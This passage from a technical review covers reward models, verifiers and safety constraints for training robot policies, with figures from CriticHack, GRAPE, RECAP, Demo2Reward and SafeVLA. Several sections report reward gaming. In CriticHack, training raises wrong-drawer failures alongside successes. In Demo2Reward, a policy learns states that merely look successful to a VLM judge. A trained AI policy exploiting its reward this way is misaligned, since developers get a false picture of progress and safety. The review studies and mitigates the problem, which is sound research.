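| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 427 | 72–77% |
| Turning objects to a new position | 68 | Low to mid 60s |
| Pouring | 30 | Low to mid 60s |
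| Using a tool | 47 | 52–62% |

The groups for pouring and tool use are small, so their results are less certain, but Tian and colleagues report a steady decline as tasks required finer execution. They also give two examples of mistakes the models missed. In one, they told their own robot to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In the other, a robot pouring nuts from a cup onto a plate spilled some outside it, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. In both cases the robot was getting closer to the goal, and these models mostly learn to detect that kind of progress.

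Tian and colleagues conclude that the models systematically overrate behaviour that people would reject. The examples support this, but the accuracy figures can't, because they measure how often the models disagree with people, not which attempt the model overrated. Some disagreements may also come from adding up progress scores. For example, a slow, successful attempt might score 10, 20, 40, 70 and 100, while a faster robot that drops the object at the end scores 30, 60, 80, 90 and 10. The failed attempt has the higher total, 270 to 240, even if every score is right. Comparing only final scores would avoid this, but would miss a collision halfway through.

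Another possible explanation is that the models lacked information. Tian and colleagues reject this as a full explanation, because people judge such behaviour well without measurements of force or touch. But RoboArena's evaluators judged in person and could notice more than the cameras recorded. If other people ranked the same attempts from the recordings alone, their accuracy would show how much of the gap is due to information the cameras missed.

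GPT-5 is also no longer among the best VLMs. Newer models probably do better, although even the best of them missed most of the cases in RRM-Bench-1K where a robot lost progress.

### Describing failures or showing them

VLMs learn about accidents and failures from the web, but a general idea of failure may not help them recognise a particular one. Tian and colleagues tested whether examples help. They used GVL because it can take examples in its prompt without any retraining, and compared three kinds of help:

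- **Written descriptions.** A language model summarised the RoboArena evaluators' comments on each task into a few common failures, such as grasping the right object but failing to release it.
- **Descriptions and recordings.** The prompt also included frames from real attempts that showed these failures.
- **Descriptions, recordings and scores.** The prompt also included a score for each moment of a failed attempt.

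Nobody had labelled the attempts moment by moment, so the researchers used GVL to produce the scores for the third version. GVL scored a pair of attempts ten times, with some randomness. The researchers kept a set of scores whose totals ranked the two attempts as the human evaluator had, and used the worse attempt's scores as the example.

| Help in the prompt | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions | No significant improvement |
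| Descriptions and recordings | About 8% better on picking, placing, pushing and pulling, but too little help on harder tasks |
| Descriptions, recordings and scores | About 10% better, even on pouring and tool use |

Failures on the simpler tasks, such as picking up the wrong object, tend to be easy for a model to detect once it has an example. On the harder tasks, the model also needed guidance on how much a fault should lower the score. In one recording, a robot seemed to be doing well until it dropped a wiper. GVL sharply lowered the robot's score at that moment only when the prompt included the scores of a failed attempt.

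This is direct evidence that a written description of what people dislike can't replace visual examples. It is consistent with MSRL, in which preferences about text helped a model judge images. MSRL trained the model on hundreds of thousands of comparisons and then on images, whereas Tian and colleagues only added a few sentences to a prompt.

It is less clear that the examples had to show failures. Ma and colleagues had already found that one successful example could triple GVL's median VOC, so any recording of the same task might help. Repeating the experiment with successful recordings would test this. The failure examples also came from the tasks used in the test, and the paper doesn't mention removing those attempts from the test set. If some remained, the model had already seen them, which could explain part of the gain.

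### Using human choices to select a VLM's scores

The method for producing scores in that experiment also offers a way to train a reward model. A VLM can cheaply propose a score for every moment, which would take a person far too long, and a person can then say which of two attempts was better. Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, a team that includes Tian, combined the two for a humanoid robot:

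1. One expert compared 100 pairs of attempts, watching each pair side by side from three cameras. The instructions covered success, clean grasps, smooth movement and safe contact.
2. GPT-5.5 proposed 12 sequences of scores for each attempt. As in GVL, it saw the frames in random order. The prompt also included a list of milestones with their scores, and a list of visible failures that always score 0.
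3. The system chose one sequence for each attempt so that the totals agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible.
4. A smaller VLM, Qwen3-VL, learned to reproduce the chosen scores. This gave one reward model for all three tasks, which the researchers did not update afterwards.

The expert never saw the proposed scores. If the expert preferred attempt A to attempt B, the system could keep any sequence for A with a higher total than B's sequence.

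The 100 comparisons covered about 200 attempts, so nearly every attempt appeared in only one pair, which makes the selection less strict than it sounds. Suppose the expert preferred A to B, but GPT-5.5 couldn't tell them apart and its 24 totals for the pair were in random order. The system would fail to match the expert's choice only if all 12 totals for B were higher than all 12 for A, and the chance of that is about one in 2.7 million. Matching the expert's choices is therefore no evidence that the scores are good. Much of their quality must come from GPT-5.5 and from the written milestones and failures, which are also a form of human guidance.

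Chen and colleagues used the reward model to label short stretches of the robot's movement. A stretch counted as good if it received more reward than 70% of the stretches that began in similar-looking situations. They then trained the policy on these labels, let the robot try again and repeated the process. The table gives success rates over 100 trials, before and after two rounds, for two policies that had started from the same demonstrations.

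| Task | Gemini Robotics On-Device | π0.5, an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Packing an object in a box | 93% → 100% | 59% → 76% |
| Putting a bottle in a carrier | 70% → 98% | 50% → 56% |
| Passing a plate from hand to hand | 53% → 96% | 5% → 30% |

One hundred comparisons is very few for improvements of this size. However, the experiment doesn't show how much the comparisons contributed, because Chen and colleagues didn't train a policy on GPT-5.5's unselected scores. They also used the same few starting layouts for practice and testing, so the robot may have become better at those layouts in particular. The expert had considered smoothness and safety, but the researchers recorded only whether each trial succeeded, so it is unknown whether the robot became gentler.

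### Applying a reward to another robot body

Human labels would also be more useful if a reward learned from one robot worked on another. People and the reward model both evaluate video, so only the embodiment changes, unlike in transfer between modalities. The reward model's scores must still reflect what people cared about, regardless of how the new arm looks.

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, tested this with a method called RAPL. An ordinary reward model has to learn from human labels both what to look at and how to score it. RAPL uses the labels only for the first part, to adjust an encoder that turns each frame into a vector. A person ranks three recordings, A, B and C, from best to worst. Training then moves the vectors so that B ends up closer to A than C does, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

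P(B is closer to A than C is) = σ(d(A, C) − d(A, B))

Here d is the distance between two recordings. If B is 0.5 from A and C is 1.3 from A, the probability is σ(0.8), or 0.69.

The method computes d using optimal transport, which matches the frames of one recording with those of the other so that the total mismatch is as low as possible. It computes the reward the same way, by matching the robot's attempt with a recording of preferred behaviour and giving a higher reward to frames that match more closely.

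In simulation, the researchers trained the encoder on 150 rankings of recordings of a Franka robot arm. The preferred behaviour was to push two objects to a goal together, not one at a time. They then scored recordings of a different arm, a Kuka, without new labels. The table shows how well each reward correlated with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Reward | Franka (same body) | Kuka (new body) |
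|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary reward model, trained on the same rankings | 0.38 | 0.31 |

Both rewards lost about a fifth of their correlation on the new arm. RAPL's was still higher there because it started higher, so these figures don't show that it transfers better. A Kuka policy trained on RAPL's reward learned about as well as one trained on the true reward, while policies trained on the rival rewards rarely succeeded. Heat maps show that RAPL's encoder responded mainly to the objects and the goal, while the ordinary reward model's responded more to the arm and the background, which may explain the difference.

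In a simpler simulation, the researchers trained the encoder on recordings of a short stick pushing objects, then used the reward to train a longer stick. The longer stick succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for the short stick. Because the longer stick is physically better at keeping objects together, this result shows that the reward was usable on a new body, but not that changing bodies improved it.

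In all of these tests, a program with access to the true reward supplied the rankings. But for a real Franka arm, the researchers collected 20 human rankings for each of three tasks and used RAPL to generate 200 more for training with DPO. In 15 trials per task, the share where the robot behaved as the user wanted rose from 20% to 80% for picking up a cup by its handle, from 20% to 50% for placing a fork and from 40% to 70% for lifting a bag of chips by its edge. With an ordinary reward model trained on the same 20 rankings, the shares were 30%, 10% and 40%. The tests with human rankings used only one robot body, so nobody has yet shown that RAPL can transfer real people's preferences to a different robot.

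The preferences in the transfer tests also concerned where the objects went, and an encoder that mostly ignores the arm suits such preferences well. If people cared about how the arm moved, such as how close its elbow came to someone's face, the encoder would have to represent the arm, which is the part of the picture that changes most from one robot to another.

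## Training robots on learned rewards

A developer with a reward model for robots still has to train a policy on it, and methods built for language models need far more attempts than a real robot can easily make. Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out in *Physical AI* (2026) that each attempt takes time, energy and equipment, and often a person to supervise it or reset the scene. A failure can also break something. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 5,040 simulated attempts for each training run in *CriticHack*, an experiment described below. At 30 seconds per attempt, one real robot would need 42 hours to make that many, plus the time to reset the scene.

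Many robot policies also lack the output probabilities that GRPO and DPO rely on. These policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Many of them use a flow model to generate a short stretch of movement from noise, much as an image generator does with a picture, so the probability of a movement is just as hard to compute as that of an image.

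### Comparing whole attempts

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, apply DPO to whole attempts. They use OpenVLA, an open VLA model that writes its movements as tokens and therefore gives each one a probability. The probability of an attempt also depends on how the objects behave, but that part is the same for the policy and the starting model, so it cancels. What remains is a sum over the steps:

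log[π(attempt)/π₀(attempt)] = Σ log[π(action)/π₀(action)]

Small changes in the probability of each action add up over a long attempt. Suppose two attempts each last 100 steps and β is 0.1. If training makes every action in the preferred attempt 1% more probable and every action in the rejected one 1% less probable, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60. Clumsy actions in the preferred attempt get the same boost as good ones.

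GRAPE's preference pairs don't come from people comparing recordings. The method creates them as follows:

1. The policy makes many attempts at each task.
2. A VLM divides the task into stages, and a language model writes a cost function for each stage, for example to penalise collisions.
3. Each attempt gets a score that combines its costs, whether it succeeded, and how probable the policy itself considered it.
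4. The system pairs the highest-scoring attempts with the lowest-scoring ones and trains the policy on these pairs. It then repeats the process with new attempts.

On a real robot, the trained policy succeeded in 50% of trials across 30 tasks, compared with 32% for imitating demonstrations and 39% for DPO applied to single steps. Ranking attempts in more detail than success or failure helped. In simulation, the full score led to 43% success, while pairing random successes with random failures led to 35%. Leaving success out of the score lowered the result to 34%, so the written cost functions couldn't replace information about success.

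### Labelling actions as better or worse than expected

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, train a flow-based VLA model without computing the probability of its movements. Their method, RECAP, turns reinforcement learning into a form of imitation:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people rate several aspects of each attempt, which the researchers combine into a label of success or failure. An operator can take over to correct a mistake.
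2. A second model, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a large penalty.
3. The value function shows whether each stretch of movement went better than expected. If it did so by more than a set threshold, the system labels the stretch "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
4. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded movements, with the label as part of its input. When the robot works on its own, the label is always positive.

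For a stretch within a successful attempt, the advantage is

advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps taken

Suppose the value function predicts that 400 steps remain. If it predicts 320 after the robot has taken 50 steps, the robot is 30 steps ahead of the original prediction, so the advantage is 30. If it predicts 380 instead, the robot is 30 steps behind, and the advantage is −30. Bad attempts are still useful as examples of what the negative label means, as low-scoring attempts are in Freeform Preference Learning.

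The resulting model, π∗0.6, made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Training on the robot's own attempts and corrections more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. In a stricter test, a T-shirt had to end up with its collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

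Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same data with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using an approximation for the missing probabilities. PPO barely improved on the starting policy. But it is designed to learn from new attempts, and most of this data came from people or older policies. The comparison therefore shows that RECAP makes better use of old data, but it doesn't show that PPO would fail with unlimited new attempts.

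RECAP still needs people to label outcomes, make corrections and reset the scene. Its reward covers only success and speed, so it reflects other things people care about, such as gentle handling, only if raters include them in their definition of success.

### Choosing actions at run time

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and apply best-of-N while the robot is working. The policy proposes several short movements, a verifier scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains its verifier on 100 attempts per task by the same policy, each labelled only by whether it eventually succeeded.

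In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a verifier raised an agent's success rate on one benchmark from 65% to 71%. A version of the verifier that received no image did equally well, possibly because the policy's written reasoning already described the scene. Without the image, however, a verifier could not detect a mistake in that description.

Best-of-N can do no better than the policy's best proposal, and choosing takes time. The method in *Do What You Say* (2025) takes 347 milliseconds to choose among ten candidates. A robot that receives 50 commands a second, as π∗0.6's does, would receive 17 in that time.

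A verifier can also make a policy worse. Liang, Lin and colleagues report a case from the study that introduced CoVer, a verifier that checks whether actions match the instruction. When the policy π0 used RoboMonkey, a verifier from a different project, its success rate in simulation on deliberately difficult instructions fell "to under a fifth", which could mean below 20% or below a fifth of the previous rate. Picking candidate actions at random would have left success roughly unchanged, so RoboMonkey must have tended to favour the worse ones.

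Developers may not be able to foresee this from published accuracy. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026), which presents CoVer, the verifier separated correct actions from randomly sampled ones with a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.78. Candidate actions from a single policy are probably more alike and harder to separate.

### When successes and mistakes rise together

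Training a policy on a reward model tests the model much harder than using it to choose among a few candidates. Luo and colleagues studied policies trained against a fixed visual reward. In their main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The upper drawer was already partly open, and the robot sometimes pulled that one instead.

The policy generated its movements with a diffusion model. The researchers treated each denoising step as a decision, as DDPO does for images, and trained the policy with PPO. The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success. For comparison, they trained other policies on RoboReward's scores and on the simulator's record of whether the drawer had opened. They also ran some of the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials per reward. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded and the percentage that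 failed by opening the wrong drawer. The last row gives the results for a remedy described below.

| Training reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward | 23.1 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Simulator's record | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
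| Robometer, re-rendered | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Training on either learned reward raised the success rate, but it raised wrong-drawer failures by at least as much. A developer who tracked only success would have thought training was going well.

Testing Robometer's accuracy beforehand would not have revealed the problem either. On the starting policy's attempts, a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. But it outscored a random wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer attempts made up just 17% of the failures, and Robometer handled the others well, so the overall figure looked good:

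0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

This could happen even if Robometer scored the right drawer above the wrong one. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the starting policy weights each attempt's starting probability by e^(r/β). Under mild optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32 because most failures achieved very little and scored low.

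If β is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score for its type of outcome, training raises successes from 17% to 30% of attempts. It also raises wrong-drawer failures, which are convincing mistakes, from 14% to 23%, while other, more obvious failures fall from 69% to 47%.

By the same rule, wrong-drawer failures should not become more common if nearly every attempt already succeeds, because the average score would then be higher than the score for those failures. Stronger optimisation can give worse results. When the researchers used GRPO to train a simpler policy that chose among 24 fixed noise sequences, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and the success rate fell. This is the more familiar kind of reward hacking, as when an image generator's pictures get worse while their scores rise.

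Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict results on a second task, stacking a red cube on a block while ignoring another cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so training could shift it toward either correct or incorrect stacks. The researchers predicted that Robometer would encourage mistakes in one of three arrangements. Training raised incorrect stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

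The same calculation can serve as a check before training. The developer runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes, and compares each kind of mistake's average score with that of the attempts it could replace. The check was correct in all nine of the researchers' studies, including seven whose results were predicted in advance. But it only covers mistakes the developer thought to label, and the studies involved two tasks.

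Their remedy works in simulation. After each attempt, the system puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, re-renders the pictures and gives them to Robometer. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have achieved nothing. As the table's last row shows, success rose while wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved did not work for the drawers, because successful attempts often nudged other objects too.

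### When only the predicted reward rises

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to put a nut on a peg, with a VLM classifying each attempt as a success or failure. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked the object up, so the policy learned to reach states that looked successful.

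Their method, Demo2Reward, uses a few demonstrations to rewrite the VLM's instruction before training begins:

1. The system cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at different moments. A person's labels show which clips include the completed task.
2. The VLM judges every clip using the current instruction.
3. A second VLM sees examples of the mistakes and proposes a new instruction.
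4. The system keeps the new instruction if it improves this score:

score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The weight is only 0.01 because the robot merely learns more slowly if the VLM misses a success, but learns the wrong behaviour if the VLM rewards an unfinished attempt. An instruction that makes the VLM reject everything would still score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the researchers run the search several times and keep the best result.

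With the original instruction, the VLM accepted every finished clip in a can-moving task, but also 26% of the unfinished ones. With the new instruction, it accepted 69% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher with the new instruction than with the original, and about as high as with a hand-written test of success.

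These accuracy figures come from the same demonstrations that the system used to choose the instruction, so errors may be more common on new attempts. The unfinished clips all come from attempts that eventually succeeded. They teach the VLM not to report success too early, but they contain no examples of a robot opening the wrong drawer. Demo2Reward therefore addresses a different mistake from the one in CriticHack, although a more precise instruction might help with both.

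### How accurate a reward has to be

Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that the harder a system optimises against a reward model, the more accurate that model needs to be. For example, if a model accepts every success and 5% of failures, a developer who uses it to filter recordings of 500 successes and 500 failures will keep 525, of which 25 are failures. That is probably clean enough for a training set.

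Choosing among candidates is riskier, but the damage from each choice is limited. If 1% of a policy's candidates contain a particular mistake, and the verifier always scores that mistake highest, the best of eight contains it 7.7% of the time:

1 − 0.99⁸ = 0.077

Training has no such limit, because each new round of attempts reinforces the mistakes that earn a high reward. The 5% error rate in the filtering example applies only to the original mixture of failures, which training changes.

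### Separate limits for safety

A developer who uses a single score must also decide how to weigh success against damage. GRAPE's safety version gives more weight to collisions when it ranks attempts. On a real robot, it reduced the collision rate from the original policy's 53% to 30%, compared with 39% for the version trained mainly to complete tasks. It succeeded in 54% of attempts, slightly below the other version's 58%. A version trained for efficiency finished in fewer steps but collided in 58% of attempts.

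In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep the task reward and the safety costs separate. Training looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose average cost stays below a set limit. In its usual form, the objective with one kind of cost is

maximise: average reward − λ · (average cost − limit)

The weight λ rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time but causes one collision per attempt, and another succeeds 60% of the time without collisions. With a fixed penalty of 0.2 per collision, the first policy scores higher, by 0.7 to 0.6. With a limit of 0.1 collisions per attempt, λ would rise until it passed 0.3, and the second policy would then score higher.

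The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, which trains for task success alone, and with FLaRe-RS, which appears to include safety penalties in the reward. All tests took place in simulated homes. Each cell gives the success rate and the average safety cost per attempt.

| Task | SafeVLA | FLaRe | FLaRe-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | 87%, 1.9 | 82%, 12.4 | 75%, 4.8 |
| Picking up an object | 93%, 0.4 | 91%, 7.1 | 92%, 7.5 |
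| Finding and picking up | 64%, 8.1 | 61%, 43.4 | 45%, 18.2 |

SafeVLA had the lowest safety cost on every task without succeeding less often, but its cost on the hardest task still averaged about eight per attempt. A limit on the average also doesn't rule out a single dangerous attempt. *VLSA* (2025) therefore argues for an additional safety layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot is moving. Costs can also be misleadingly low, because the robot has less time to cause harm when an attempt ends early, as *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) notes.

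SafeVLA's costs come from rules the researchers wrote, not from human preferences. The rules cover five kinds of danger, such as getting stuck in a corner, damaging fragile objects near the target or touching a hot stove. The simulator checks these rules and adds a cost of 1 for each violation. These costs are hard to exploit, but they only cover dangers that somebody has written down and the simulator can detect. None of the five rules covers moving too fast near a person, for example.

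*ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces the hand-labelled costs with safety scores that a VLM assigns using a written rubric. Across five benchmarks, it reduced the average safety cost by 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised success. A VLM can judge dangers that are hard to write as a rule, but its scores are again learned judgements, and a policy could learn to exploit their errors.
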